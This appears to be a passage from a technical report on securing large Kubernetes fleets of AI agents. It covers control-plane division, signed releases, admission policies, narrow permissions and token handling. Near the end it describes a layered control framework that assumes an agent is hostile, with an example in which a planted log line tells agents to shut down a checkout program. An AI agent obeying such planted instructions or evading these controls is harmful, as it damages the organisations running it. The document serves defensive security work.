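Suppose there are four hours of outage a year, each hour without the agent costs $500, the chance of theft is 1%, and the longer lifetime adds 20 hours. Keeping the agent running through outages is then worth $2,000 a year. If an intruder could only read invoices and do $1,000 of damage an hour, the expected harm is $200, so the agent should continue. The expected harm rises to $10,000 if the intruder could release payments and do $50,000 of damage an hour, and the agent should then stop.

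An intruder could send the largest payment in the first minute, so a shorter lifetime may do little to limit the damage. It is better for the payment system to check for a current approval each time and refuse the payment if it can't get an answer. The invoice checker can then keep reading and flagging invoices throughout an outage, and only the payments wait.

The same reasoning gives different rules for different agents:

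| Agent or action | Worst likely harm | Rule during an outage |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from public documents | Wrong answers | Continue for as long as possible |
| Reading and flagging invoices | Disclosure of invoices | Continue until the cloud session ends |
| Releasing payments | Money that may be impossible to recover | Refuse without a current approval |
| Repairing programs in all six clusters | Loss of control over 900 agents | Stop, and require new authorisation afterwards |

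Agents that keep running during an outage need an emergency stop that works without the API server. When the outage ends, the repair agent should discard any changes it has queued and read the current state of the clusters before it changes anything, because the queued changes are based on an old view of the clusters and engineers may have made emergency repairs in the meantime.

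## Dividing the control plane so that one capture does not yield every agent

The ability to keep working when the control plane fails does not protect an agent from an intruder who captures it. In the example fleet, an intruder who captures the hub can alter 900 agents, however good the caches are. To reduce that number, an organisation has to split the authority so that whoever holds one part can alter only some of the agents.

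### Levels of division

Namespaces are the easiest way to divide a fleet. An engineer with rights only in `finance` can reach only the ten agents there. But the 15 namespaces in a cluster share an API server, an etcd database, operators and usually nodes. Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* notes that some objects, including admission webhooks and the definitions of new object types, belong to no namespace, so namespaces can't divide them.

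The cluster is the only strong security boundary in Kubernetes, according to AWS's *Tenant Isolation*, because an intruder on one node may be able to reach the rest of the cluster. Reserving nodes for particular teams helps a little. In the example, each of a cluster's 15 namespaces could have its own node. An intruder on one node would still get ten agents, but those agents would share one cloud role instead of having as many as ten.

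Virtual clusters go further by giving each team its own API server, controllers and etcd, which run on top of an ordinary cluster. If the finance team runs kagent in its own virtual cluster, that operator can reach ten agents instead of 150. The pods still share nodes, though, and the administrator of the underlying cluster can reach all 150.

Some products, such as Red Hat's hosted control planes, separate the worker machines but run the control planes together as pods on a hosting cluster. If all six of the fleet's control planes ran on one hosting cluster, that cluster's administrator could reach 900 agents, although a list of clusters would still show six.

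Separate clusters have a similar weakness in the cluster that manages them. Kubernetes (2021) describes a cluster per tenant as full isolation of the control plane, and notes that one management cluster may create them all through a project called Cluster API. For each cluster it builds, Cluster API normally keeps an administrator login in a Secret on that management cluster. k0rdent, the hub in Ramhit's design, is built on Cluster API.

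The administrator of a cloud account can usually take over every cluster in it, so an attacker who gains that access can usually capture them all. Andrew Martin, who runs the security consultancy ControlPlane, considers the account the most important layer. In KubeFM's *Kubernetes Security for Regulated AI Workloads* (2026), he argues that an organisation should be able to discard a whole account and rebuild its contents from code, but says that no single layer is enough. A deployment tool can still connect separate accounts. For example, AWS documents how its managed version of Argo CD deploys to clusters in other accounts.

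The highest level is a separate hub for each cloud or each class of risk. With one hub per cloud, each hub reaches 300 of the 900 agents. As an example of dividing by risk, suppose 150 of the agents can move money and the others only read and report. If those 150 have their own cluster and hub, an intruder who captures the other hub gets 750 agents, none of which can make a payment. This separation protects payments only if the payment agents don't act on text that the other agents write.

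| Division | What the attacker holds | Agents within reach | Shared parts that raise the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namespaces | One namespace | 10 | Operators, nodes and the API server: up to 150 |
| Virtual clusters, one per namespace | One virtual control plane | 10 | Nodes and the underlying cluster: up to 150 |
| Separate clusters | One cluster's control plane | 150 | The cloud account: 300; the hub: 900 |
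| Separate cloud accounts, one per cluster | One account | 150 | The hub, or the account that contains it: 900 |
| Separate hub per cloud | One hub | 300 | Git, image registry and administrator logins: up to 900 |

### Push and pull

In a push design, the hub logs in to its members and changes them. In a pull design, a program in each member connects to the hub, or directly to a Git repository, and fetches that member's configuration.

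Argo CD normally pushes changes from a hub to its member clusters. Argo CD's *Security* explains that the hub's default role in each member is equivalent to cluster administrator. Since Argo CD 2.4, registering a member that runs Kubernetes 1.24 has created a token that never expires, so a forgotten backup of such a hub can contain working administrator credentials years later.

The argocd-agent project converts Argo CD to a pull design. (The "agent" is a program in each member cluster, not an AI agent.) The project's *Architectural overview* calls the credentials stored on a classic hub a "concentrated security risk". With argocd-agent, the hub has no credentials for its member clusters, and the members don't have to expose their API servers to it.

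Changing the hub from push to pull removes one way to lose the fleet. Suppose a push hub has a 2% chance per year of capture, and half of that risk comes from intruders who can copy its data but not change anything. (These probabilities and all those below are invented.) Changing to pull would cut the risk to 1% and the expected loss from 18 agents a year to nine. The other 1% remains because an intruder who can change the hub's data can still change what the members run.

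In argocd-agent's managed mode, an intruder with write access to the hub can edit an application's record. argocd-agent's program in the member cluster fetches the edit, and the cluster's own copy of Argo CD applies it with valid local permissions. If a local engineer changes the record back, the program reverts the repair because it didn't come from the hub. argocd-agent's *Managed mode* lists the possible spread of a hub compromise as one reason not to choose this mode.

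In Open Cluster Management, the open-source project on which Red Hat's hub is built, member clusters also pull their work from the hub, in the form of ManifestWork objects. The project's *Work Distribution* states that deleting a ManifestWork also deletes everything it installed in the member cluster, unless its settings specify otherwise. Those settings are part of the same object on the hub, so they protect against a careless deletion but not against an intruder who can edit the object before deleting it.

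Pull hubs may also have a direct way into their members. argocd-agent's *Features Overview* describes a web terminal that lets a user at the hub run commands in a member's pods. Open Cluster Management's *Documentation* describes an optional tunnel from the hub to its members. Karmada supports both push and pull, but according to its *Cluster Registration*, some advanced functions need direct access to members even in pull mode. Fleet, Rancher's deployment tool, requires a stored login for a new member when registration starts from the hub, according to its *Register Downstream Clusters*.

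| Design | Member logins on the hub | What an intruder who controls the hub can do |
|---|---|---|
| Argo CD, classic | Yes | Anything the stored logins allow, by default full administration |
| Karmada, push | Yes | Change members directly |
| Karmada, pull | Not for ordinary deployment | Publish configuration that members apply |
| Open Cluster Management | No | Publish configuration that members apply |
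| argocd-agent, managed mode | No | Publish configuration that members apply |
| argocd-agent, autonomous mode | No | Start or stop a synchronisation, but not edit the configuration |
| Flux, with its own copy in each cluster | No hub needed | Not applicable: authority lies in the Git repository |

In pull mode, each member cluster logs in to the hub, and flaws in that login can expose the other members. Open Cluster Management requires approval from both sides before a cluster joins, but its check on certificate renewals was faulty. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4740*, submitted to NVD in April (NVD, *CVE-2026-4740*, 2026), explains that the administrator of one member could forge a certificate that the hub's controller would approve, and might then gain control of other members and the hub. An earlier flaw in Karmada's pull mode had much the same effect. Dividing the hub limits the damage even if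 every hub runs the same faulty software. With one hub per cloud, an intruder in one member could reach 300 agents this way instead of 900.

The last two designs in the table give the hub little or no authority. Flux, another GitOps program, usually runs in each cluster and fetches configuration directly from Git. In argocd-agent's autonomous mode, member clusters also hold their own configuration, and the hub mainly displays it. Its documentation page *Autonomous mode* says the hub will be neither a single point of failure nor a single point of compromise. That may be true of the hub, but all six clusters can still follow one repository. Argo CD checks for changes every three minutes by default, so if the clusters apply changes automatically, a malicious merge could reach 900 agents almost at once.

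According to the argocd-agent project, migrating from an existing Argo CD setup requires careful planning and interrupts service, though the old and new designs can run side by side.

### Signed changes

If each member applies only configuration with a valid signature, an intruder who controls the hub or the Git server but not the signing key can't introduce new instructions. Flux can verify a signature on a Git commit or on a packaged set of configuration files before using the contents. For agents, the signature has to cover prompts, model endpoints and approval lists, because signing only the container images would leave most of an agent's behavior unprotected.

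The member has to make the check itself, under rules the hub can't change. Argo CD can also require signed commits, but it keeps the list of accepted keys in an AppProject object, and in managed mode AppProjects come from the hub, so an intruder on the hub could remove the requirement. Managed mode also lets members use a server on the hub to turn Git files into Kubernetes objects. In that case, checking the signature on the files doesn't verify the objects the server returns.

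Signatures can also cover less than the people who rely on them assume:

- GitHub signs merges made on its website with its own key. If members accept that key, anyone who can merge there can produce a valid signature.
- If a member checks only the newest commit, an intruder can add an unsigned change and wait for an engineer to sign the next commit on top of it.
- Signed files may refer to content elsewhere. Argo CD warns that configuration in a trusted repository can draw in files from repositories outside the approved list. The reference should include a digest, so that the signature covers the contents as well as the address.
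- An old release keeps its valid signature after somebody finds a flaw in it. Members should therefore refuse to go back to an earlier version without a newly signed instruction.

People or systems outside the hub should hold the signing keys. If the build system signs everything it receives, an attacker who captures it can get anything signed without stealing the key.

### Local policy that the hub cannot alter

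A local admission policy can reject a dangerous change even if the signature is valid. In the invoice example, each member could require human approval for `release_payment`. Kubernetes lets an administrator write the central condition like this:

```yaml
validations:
- expression: >-
    !has(object.spec.declarative) ||
    !has(object.spec.declarative.tools) ||
    object.spec.declarative.tools.all(t,
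      !has(t.mcpServer) ||
      (has(t.mcpServer.toolNames) &&
       !('release_payment' in t.mcpServer.toolNames)) ||
      (has(t.mcpServer.requireApproval) &&
       'release_payment' in t.mcpServer.requireApproval))
  message: "release_payment requires human approval"
```

An intruder who controls the hub can publish an Agent object without the approval line, but a rule on the member's API server rejects it. The intruder could still replace the agent's container with a program that ignores the list, so another rule has to restrict both images and direct edits to Deployments.

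The policy is useless if the hub can remove it, and Open Cluster Management's default permissions make that possible. The program that applies ManifestWork objects has Kubernetes' built-in `admin` role and can also create roles and bindings, including ones with more rights than its own. Open Cluster Management notes that the hub can use a ManifestWork to give this program further permissions, which could include the right to delete admission policies. In Red Hat's commercial version, the program has `cluster-admin` from the start, according to an entry in the company's issue tracker.

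Local policy holds only if the cluster's own administrators remove the program's control over roles. They must also keep the program out of namespaces that contain more powerful service accounts, because it can create pods that run as those accounts. The policies should come from a separate repository with different approvers.

Another entry in Red Hat's tracker proposes that the member check whether the owner of a ManifestWork has sufficient local permission. This would restrict an ordinary hub user who requests more than their local permission allows, but it wouldn't stop an intruder who controls the hub if the member relies on the hub to identify the owner.

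Local policy in a member cluster can't restrain a hub that also has credentials for the cluster's cloud account, because an intruder in the hub could delete the cluster and build another without the policy. An organisation that wants this protection therefore has to separate the system that creates clusters from the one that deploys agents, and give them different administrators.

### Staged release with a waiting time

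Staging a release can limit a malicious change as well as a faulty one, provided that somebody notices the change during the wait. Suppose a change reaches one cluster a day, and each day there is an independent chance d that somebody detects it and stops the release. The expected number of clusters it reaches is

(1 − (1 − d)⁶) / d,

and the chance that it reaches all six is (1 − d)⁵. If d is 50%, the change reaches about two clusters on average, or 295 agents, and there is a 3% chance that it reaches all 900. If d is 10%, it reaches 703 agents on average and has a 59% chance of reaching them all. At Hugging Face, where the alert paged nobody, waiting would have achieved little.

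The members have to enforce the delay, because an intruder who controls the hub can skip a schedule stored there. A small program in each member could record when it first received a signed release and refuse to apply it until, say, two days have passed on the member's own clock. If each member has a different delay, the release proceeds in stages and the hub cannot speed it up.

Argocd-agent's autonomous mode has few built-in tools for staged releases across clusters. An organisation using it can give each cluster its own branch in Git and merge a release into one branch at a time. The branches need different approvers, or one stolen account could merge into every branch at once.

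Some security fixes are too urgent to wait, so members could accept a release early if it carries a second signature from another team and changes only image digests. An intruder with one key would still have to wait. An intruder with both could replace programs quickly but couldn't use the fast route to rewrite prompts.

### The chance of losing everything

Suppose one control plane governs all 900 agents and has a 2% chance per year of being captured. The expected loss is 0.02 × 900 = 18 agents a year, with a 2% chance of losing all 900. Six separate control planes, each with 150 agents and a 2% annual risk, have the same expected loss. But if their risks were fully independent, the chance of losing all six in one year would be 0.02⁶, or about one in 16 billion.

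No real organisation should believe that number, because some events affect all six. Reliability engineers often represent this with a beta factor, β, the share of each part's risk that comes from a common cause. Let p be the yearly chance that a given cluster falls. A common event with probability βp takes all six. If it doesn't happen, each cluster falls independently with probability

q = (p − βp) / (1 − βp),

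which keeps the total risk for each cluster at p. Then

P(some loss) = 1 − (1 − βp)(1 − q)⁶

P(losing all) = βp + (1 − βp)q⁶.

With p = 2% and β = 0.1, the common event has a probability of 0.2%, and q is about 1.8%. The chance of losing at least some agents is about 10.5%. The chance of losing all of them is 0.2%, almost entirely from the common event.

| Share of risk from a common cause | Chance of some loss | Chance of losing all 900 | Expected loss |
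|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | Practically zero | 18 agents |
| One tenth | 10.5% | 0.2% | 18 agents |
| One half | 6.9% | 1% | 18 agents |
| All of it | 2% | 2% | 18 agents |

In the bottom row, six clusters are no better than one. Hugging Face's clusters were close to this case because of a shared broker login, until the company shut the broker down.

An organisation can estimate β by listing what its clusters share. An intruder who controls the identity provider, the service through which staff log in, can pose as the administrator of any cluster. A shared image registry puts at risk every cluster that fetches images by tag. Six repositories in one Git organisation have the same owners, who can usually change the approval rules for all of them. An administrator's laptop may have open sessions on all six clusters.

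Suppose each cluster has a 1.8% risk of its own, and the shared parts have these yearly chances of capture: 0.2% for the identity provider, 0.2% for the registry, 0.3% for the Git organisation and 0.5% for the laptop. The chance that at least one of them falls is

1 − 0.998 × 0.998 × 0.997 × 0.995 ≈ 1.2%.

That is six times the 0.2% assumed above, and it makes β about 0.4. The laptop contributes most, so separate administrators for each cluster, or at least separate machines, would reduce the common risk more than a second registry would.

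Clusters that run identical software can also fail together. One flaw in an operator can expose every cluster that runs it, and OpenAI's 2024 outage spread to hundreds of clusters because they all received the same monitoring service. Running different software in each cluster would reduce this risk, but few teams can maintain six different systems well. Releasing updates in stages at least prevents a new flaw from reaching every cluster on the same day.

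### Why several clouds do not give independence

Using three clouds protects against the loss of one provider, but it can make capture more likely. Because the example fleet's hub runs in AWS, an intruder can take over an Azure cluster through either the Azure account or the AWS account. Suppose each cloud account has an independent 1% chance of capture per year and there are no other risks.

| Arrangement | Expected loss per year | Chance of losing all 900 |
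|---|---|---|
| All clusters and the hub in one AWS account | 9 agents | 1% |
| Three clouds, one hub in AWS | 15 agents | 1% |
| Three clouds, a separate hub in each | 9 agents | One in a million |

The second arrangement is the worst of the three. It has the same chance of total loss as the first, but a higher expected loss because the Azure and Google clusters depend on the security of two accounts. With a hub in each cloud, the chance of losing everything falls to one in a million, but only if the three clouds share nothing else. Shared logins, shared repositories, federated cloud roles or a model endpoint that every agent uses would raise it again.

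An organisation can enforce the separation by dividing the fleet into cells, each with its own hub, cloud accounts, administrator logins, repository, registry, signing keys and everything else through which someone could alter its agents. Each cloud could be a cell of 300 agents, or each cluster a cell of 150, but a cell should be small enough that the organisation could survive losing it. To test the boundary, an auditor can trace the access of every identity in the inventory and check that it reaches agents in only one cell.

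Complete separation is rarely practical, since the same company owns and pays for everything. A shared service can remain outside the cells if it can't change them. For example, all cells could send their logs to one store. They could also receive proposed releases from one team, provided each cell checks signatures and applies its own policy and delay.

### The objection from sprawl

More clusters mean more work, and neglected clusters are easier to break into. *Kubernetes Multi-Tenancy*, from the technology consultancy WWT, says each new cluster adds a control plane, an upgrade cycle and a set of policies to maintain. AWS adds that clusters can't share spare computing capacity, so some stand underused while others are overloaded. Virtual clusters need less hardware, but they still take as much attention to manage. Stakater, which sells software for this problem, makes the fair point in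 *Multi-Tenant Kubernetes Architecture* that thirty virtual clusters have "the same governance problem" as thirty namespaces.

Sprawl raises p in the calculation. If a team that patched one cluster promptly falls behind with six, and the risk to each rises from 2% to 4%, the expected loss doubles from 18 agents to 36. With β at 0.1, the chance of losing every agent is still only 0.4%, compared with 2% for the single control plane. It would reach 2% only if neglect raised the risk to each cluster to 20%.

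But sprawl can also raise β. AWS says that an organisation with many clusters will probably have to buy or build tools to manage them. If such a tool can change every cluster, it is a new single point of capture, even though the organisation is paying for six clusters.

Which design is safer also depends on how the damage grows with the number of agents lost. In the table's first case, losing one cluster of six costs $1 million, while losing all 900 agents costs $30 million because the business stops. In the second, any capture costs $5 million, perhaps because every cluster can access the same customer database.

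| Design | Yearly expected cost if total loss is far worse | Yearly expected cost if any capture is equally bad |
|---|---|---|
| One control plane, 2% risk | $600,000 | $100,000 |
| Six, 2% each, one tenth common | $168,000 | $530,000 |
| Six, 4% each, one tenth common | $336,000 | $1,010,000 |
| Six, 4% each, one half common | $720,000 | $670,000 |

If losing every agent at once is far worse than losing some of them, six control planes have a lower expected loss than one, even with twice the risk each, as long as they remain mostly independent. If half of that risk is common to all six, their expected loss is higher than the single control plane's in both columns.

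If any capture is equally bad, one well-run control plane is safer than any arrangement of six, because each extra cluster gives an attacker another route to the same database. A better remedy than consolidating is to allow only one small cluster to reach the database. The organisation can then choose how many other clusters to run on other grounds, since none of them offers a route to it.

Fewer clusters are also safer when the staff can't keep up with maintenance. A team that can install an urgent fix in two clusters within a day, but needs two weeks for six, should probably run two. One would hold the agents that can move money or change production systems, and the other would hold the rest. Each should have its own administrator login and cloud account. A third cluster makes sense once the team can patch it as quickly as the first two.

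## Reducing the permissions and credentials that remain

Splitting a fleet into cells limits how many agents an intruder can reach through one hub or cloud account. Agents and tools within a cell still have accounts, tokens and cloud roles, often with more rights than they use. An intruder who starts in one pod, as at Hugging Face, relies on those unused rights to get further.

### One account for each agent

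The first step is to give each agent its own service account, because RBAC rules, cloud roles and admission policies can all target an individual account. While ten finance agents share one account, restricting the invoice checker also restricts the other nine. kagent gives each agent its own account by default, which makes the change easy inside the cluster. The cloud side takes more work because the example fleet has 90 cloud roles, one per namespace, and would need 900.

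Separate roles are worth the extra work when agents need different permissions. Suppose only two of the ten finance agents need to write to the storage that holds payment instructions. If each agent has an independent 1% chance per year of being captured, the chance that an intruder gains that write access in a year is 9.6% if all ten share a role and 2% if they have separate roles.

Separate service accounts protect agents from one another, but not from people and programs with broader permissions. Anyone who can create pods in the `finance` namespace can still run one under any service account there.

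An agent with its own account can also do things for a user that the user isn't allowed to do. For example, a repair agent might have permission to restart programs in all 15 namespaces. If an engineer with rights only in `finance` asks it to restart a payroll program outside that namespace, the agent succeeds because RBAC checks the agent's rights, not the engineer's. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) recommends that the agent present the engineer's authority together with its own, so that a tool allows only what both may do.

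For direct calls to the Kubernetes API, he suggests impersonation, in which the agent makes the request in the engineer's name and the audit log records both the agent and the engineer. RBAC then checks only the engineer's rights. An agent that may impersonate a cluster administrator can act as one, so the impersonation permission has to list the users it covers and exclude administrators.

### No token for agents that never call Kubernetes

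The invoice checker calls a model and a tool server. It doesn't need the Kubernetes API, but by default Kubernetes puts an API token for the pod's service account in the pod. The setting `automountServiceAccountToken: false` prevents this. An intruder in the pod then can't use the account's rights, even if somebody later gives the account a powerful role by mistake. In the marimo intrusion, this setting would have closed the route from the notebook to the cluster's Secrets.

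The intruder can still take the model key and the accounting login. Cloud access also remains, because this setting doesn't remove the second token, which federation uses and which has a different audience. Anyone who can edit the agent's Deployment can also turn the API token back on.

The setting matters most for sandboxes, where agents run code that a model has just written. Podala Narasimha adds monitoring software on the node, which kills any sandbox process that opens the folder where the token would be. This also covers a sandbox that received a token by accident.

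### A narrow role for agents that do

Some agents do need the API. Suppose a repair agent in `finance` restarts programs that have stopped responding. A team in a hurry might give it this role across the whole cluster:

```yaml
rules:
- apiGroups: ["*"]
  resources: ["*"]
  verbs: ["*"]
```

To do its job, the agent has to see the pods in one namespace, read their logs and delete a pod that hangs, after which a controller starts an identical one. A role confined to `finance` can grant exactly that:

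```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  name: repair-agent
  namespace: finance
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods", "events"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch"]
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods/log"]
  verbs: ["get"]
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods"]
  verbs: ["delete"]
```

The table shows what an intruder who captures the repair agent gets, including the agent's own two secrets and one cloud role.

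| Repair agent's role | Other agents it can alter | Secrets | Cloud roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, across the cluster | 149 | 300 | 15 |
| Built-in `edit` role in `finance` | 9 | 20 | 1 |
| Change Deployments in `finance` | 9 | 20 | 1 |
| Read and delete pods in `finance` | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The third row grants as much access as the second, though it looks modest, because an agent that can change a Deployment can also change which service account and Secrets its pods use. Podala Narasimha excludes four kinds of permission from agents' roles: running commands in pods, reading Secrets, creating service account tokens and changing RBAC objects. He doesn't exclude creating pods, although Kubernetes lists it among the permissions that can lead to administrator access.

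An intruder with the narrow role can still repeatedly delete the pods of all ten finance agents, and a restart at the wrong moment might repeat a payment. The intruder could also read any password written directly into a pod's description instead of stored in a Secret.

### Limits on a valid token

Deleting pods is a blunt way to restart a program. A rolling restart replaces them gradually, but it requires permission to change the Deployment, which brings back the reach in the third row. As with a patching tool, an admission policy can supply the limit that RBAC can't. The central part of one for the repair agent might look like this:

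```yaml
matchConstraints:
  resourceRules:
  - apiGroups: ["apps"]
    apiVersions: ["v1"]
    operations: ["UPDATE"]
    resources: ["deployments"]
matchConditions:
- name: only-the-repair-agent
  expression: >-
    request.userInfo.username ==
    'system:serviceaccount:finance:repair-agent'
validations:
- expression: "object.spec.template.spec == oldObject.spec.template.spec"
  message: "the repair agent may restart programs but not change them"
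- expression: "object.spec.replicas > 0"
  message: "the repair agent may not scale programs to zero"
```

The first validation compares the pod settings before and after the change, including the image, the service account and the attached Secrets. A rolling restart passes because it only writes a timestamp into an annotation, which the validation doesn't compare. Some add-ons act on annotations, so a stricter version would allow no annotation change except that timestamp.

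The API server applies the rule after it has accepted the token and checked RBAC, so the rule also limits an intruder who copies the token and uses it from another program. Podala Narasimha points out that such an intruder can use the token to bypass checks in the layer between an agent and its tools.

His own sample policy is wider in that it stops agents from changing workloads in system namespaces or their own namespace, deleting workloads, or scaling them to zero. But it is weaker because it doesn't check images or service accounts, so an agent with permission to update a Deployment could still replace the program that the Deployment runs. It also matches only accounts in a namespace called `agents`. His design sends changes through tool servers that have their own accounts elsewhere, so a team that copies the sample has to add those accounts to the condition.

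### Why an administrator can remove the policy

An admission policy is an object in the cluster, so anyone with the right permission can delete it. Another policy can't prevent this, because Kubernetes doesn't apply ordinary admission policies to admission policies. If it did, a faulty policy could block its own repair. A cluster administrator, or a hub with administrator rights in the cluster, can therefore delete the policy and then use the repair agent's token without the policy's restrictions.

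Kubernetes 1.36 introduced a partial remedy as an experimental feature (Kubernetes, 2026). An administrator can put policies in files on the control plane machine, and the API server loads them before it accepts any requests. Nobody can remove these policies through the API, and they can reject attempts to delete ordinary policies. The feature moved to beta in version 1.37 on 26 August (Kubernetes, 2026). Version 1.37 is still the latest release in November, with 1.38 scheduled for 16 December.

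In the example fleet, an intruder who controls the hub but can reach a member only through its API therefore can't switch off the member's rules. An administrator who can start a pod on the control plane machine, with access to its disk, could still edit the files, so the project's claim that a cluster administrator can't remove the rules is too strong. The project's sample policy against privileged pods exempts the `kube-system` namespace, so it wouldn't prevent this in a cluster whose control plane machines also run pods. Customers of hosted Kubernetes don't control how the API server starts, so they depend on the provider to offer the feature.

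The Kubernetes design document, *KEP-5793*, also makes administrators responsible for keeping the files identical on every API server. If one of three servers lacks a file and requests are spread evenly, a forbidden change gets through about one time in three. The API servers publish a fingerprint of their files so that monitoring can detect differences.

### Cloud credentials that work from one place only

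A trust policy limits a cloud role to one service account in one namespace of one cluster if it checks the token's issuer, subject and audience. The issuer is easy to overlook in a fleet configured from one Git repository, because the same files create an account called `invoice-checker` in a namespace called `finance` in every cluster. The account's tokens have the same subject in all six clusters, and only the issuer distinguishes them.

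Hosted services make it possible to tell which cluster issued a token. AWS's *Fetch signing keys to validate OIDC tokens* (2026) explains that each cluster has its own public address for the keys that verify its tokens. HashiCorp's *Vault JWT auth with public signing keys in EKS and AKS* describes how to combine the keys of several clusters in one login method for Vault, the company's secret store. This is convenient, but if the login rules then check only the token's subject, an intruder in any of those clusters can create the right namespace and account and obtain the invoice checker's credentials. If each of the six clusters has an independent 1% risk of capture per year, the yearly chance that an intruder can do this rises from 1% to 5.9%.

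The credentials should also expire quickly. Kubernetes' *KEP-1205* allowed tokens to last many years to ease the move from older, permanent ones, so an administrator should set a maximum token lifetime on the API server. For systems that don't accept cluster tokens, such as an old accounting program, InfoQ recommends short-lived credentials from Vault with narrow permissions.

Anyone who copies a short-lived token can use it until it expires. Pod certificates, which became stable in Kubernetes 1.37, are harder to steal in transit. The kubelet creates a private key for the pod, requests a certificate and renews it automatically (Kubernetes, 2025). The pod proves that it has the key without sending it, so a service that logs its traffic can't leak a reusable credential. An intruder inside the pod can still copy the key from its files.

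None of these conditions restrains a cluster administrator, who can still request a valid token for any account.

### No access to the metadata service

A network rule can stop pods from contacting the cloud's metadata service, the step that took the Hugging Face intruder from a pod to its node. In the example, the rule keeps an intruder in the invoice checker's pod from using the node's identity, which could expose the other nine agents on that node or, if a powerful program runs there, all 150 in the cluster. On AWS, an administrator can also limit the service's replies to one network hop, which normally keeps them from reaching pods.

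Agents that use the node's cloud role will lose cloud access when this happens, so they need their own roles first. The rule may also not cover pods that share their node's network. Kubernetes' strictest built-in pod security profile forbids that sharing, and Podala Narasimha recommends the profile for every namespace that contains agents or sandboxes.

Blocking the service doesn't protect the agent's own credentials, and it doesn't help if the intruder escapes from the container and controls the node directly.

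### Signing keys outside the cluster

The key that signs service account tokens normally sits in a file on the control plane machine. An intruder who copies it can keep forging tokens after being removed from the system. Replacing the key regularly limits how long this works, but Azure's *Service Account Key Rotation* gives an interval of three months for Microsoft's hosted Kubernetes, which still leaves an intruder a long time to use a copied key.

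Kubernetes' *KEP-740* (2019) moves token signing to a separate program, which can keep the key in special hardware or a cloud key service. The API server sends each token's contents to this program and receives a signature, but never the key. Kubernetes (2026) declared external signing stable in version 1.36, released in April. According to Last Week in Kubernetes Development, major cloud providers had integrated it by then.

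An intruder who controls the API server can forge tokens without stealing the key, because the API server still sets each token's contents. With external signing, the intruder can't forge any more tokens once the organisation has removed their access, and those already signed stop working when they expire. The signing program can specify a maximum lifetime, but the API server enforces it, so an intruder there could presumably ignore the limit unless the signer also checks the token's contents.

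External signing can also make forged credentials easier to detect, because a key service can log each signature it makes. Google Cloud's *Run your own certificate authorities and keys in GKE* explains how customers can run their control plane with keys they manage. Google Cloud's *Verify identity issuance and usage* shows how to match the credentials issued in a cluster against the key service's log. A signature without a matching credential would be a reason to investigate.

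The Kubernetes project measured a delay of about 1 millisecond per token, but its test signer signed locally, so a remote key service would add its own response time. Availability is a bigger concern. If the signer fails, the API server can't issue new tokens, and agents start to lose the ones they have, as they would in a control plane outage. An API server that restarts during the failure won't come back up. If all six clusters shared a signing service, its failure could therefore stop the whole fleet, and anyone who stole a shared key could use all 90 cloud roles.

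### A framework that assumes the agent is hostile

Podala Narasimha combines most of these reductions in one design for agents that operate clusters. He starts from the premise that a language model can't serve as a security boundary. He assumes that once an agent follows a planted instruction, the attacker controls all its later choices, and he asks which controls outside the agent would still work. He arranges these controls in seven layers.

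| Layer | Main controls |
|---|---|
| Identity | Separate accounts, no unnecessary tokens, short-lived cloud credentials |
| Authorisation and admission | Roles limited to a namespace and mostly read-only; rules on the content of changes |
| Execution isolation | gVisor or Kata Containers, with a new sandbox for each session |
| Network | Outgoing connections only to listed addresses |
| Tool mediation | A gateway that checks each tool call and its arguments |
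| Data and secrets | Credentials kept in tool servers, where the model never sees them |
| Detection and response | Monitoring of processes and logs, and a way to disable an agent |

Human approval and spending limits apply across all seven. In one of his examples, an attacker writes a log line with an instruction for agents to shut down a checkout program. A separate agent with read-only tools summarises the log, so the agent that plans repairs doesn't read the line directly. If the planning agent still plans the shutdown, the gateway blocks the call, and if the gateway is misconfigured, the admission policy rejects the change.

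The sample network rules, however, let agents look up any host name, and an intruder can hide stolen data in those names. He does acknowledge that data can leave through the model endpoint, which the agent has to reach.

His comparison of the hosted services of Amazon (EKS), Microsoft (AKS) and Google (GKE) draws on the providers' documentation as of late 2026.

| | EKS | AKS | GKE |
|---|---|---|---|
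| Isolation for untrusted code | No managed option; the customer installs gVisor or Kata Containers | Managed Kata Containers, on Azure Linux nodes | Managed gVisor, with a managed version of Agent Sandbox |
| Outgoing rules by host name | Not in the standard network software; needs Cilium or a proxy | Paid add-on, which may slow down above about 1,000 requests a second per pod | Built in with one type of network; at most 50 addresses per name |
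| Where a service account gets its cloud role | Pod Identity association, or the role's trust policy | Federated credential in Microsoft Entra | Google IAM policy |

The example fleet runs 300 agents on each of these services. The organisation would have to install and patch the isolation software itself for the AWS agents that write and run code. The last row affects who can widen an agent's access. Podala Narasimha wants a central platform team to own these links in every cloud, so that an agent with write access to its own namespace can't give itself a role with more access.

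The work is a single-author preprint. It contains no measurements of how often attacks succeed, how much the controls slow agents down or what they cost. The author rated the coverage of each threat himself. He proposes experiments for others to run. A team could run one of them now by turning off the upper layers in a test cluster and checking whether the next layer stops the attack alone.

The framework also treats the Kubernetes control plane as trusted, so it protects the orchestrator from agents but does not protect agents from a compromised orchestrator. The gateway, the network rules and the admission policy are separate obstacles to a hostile agent. An intruder who controls the API server can change all three, because Kubernetes stores the network rules and the policy as objects and runs the gateway as an ordinary program.

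### Secrets that the control plane cannot read

Confidential computing can reduce the trust that agents have to place in the control plane. It uses processors that encrypt a virtual machine's memory and can prove which software started inside it. The proof is called attestation. Suppose the invoice checker runs in such a machine and needs the key that authorises payments:

1. The processor starts the virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that the host machine's software never receives.
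2. As it does so, it calculates a measurement, a digest of the software loaded at the start, such as the firmware and the operating system.
3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement. Its signing key can be traced to the manufacturer, such as AMD or Intel.
4. An attestation service outside the cluster checks the signature and compares the measurement with its reference values, the digests of software that the organisation has approved.
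5. If they match and the service's policy allows it, the service sends the payment key to the virtual machine.

kvant's *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026) explains that without the reference values, the service would accept any correctly signed report, including one from a modified operating system. The application's container image also needs to be checked. Red Hat describes a set-up in which the virtual machine verifies the image's signature before running it, so a registry can't substitute another image unnoticed.

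The cluster then stores only a placeholder for the key. Confidential DevHub's *Attestation* calls this a sealed secret. It looks like an ordinary Secret, and software inside the virtual machine replaces it with the real value at startup. An intruder who reads every Secret in the cluster, as one did at Hugging Face, would get only placeholders.

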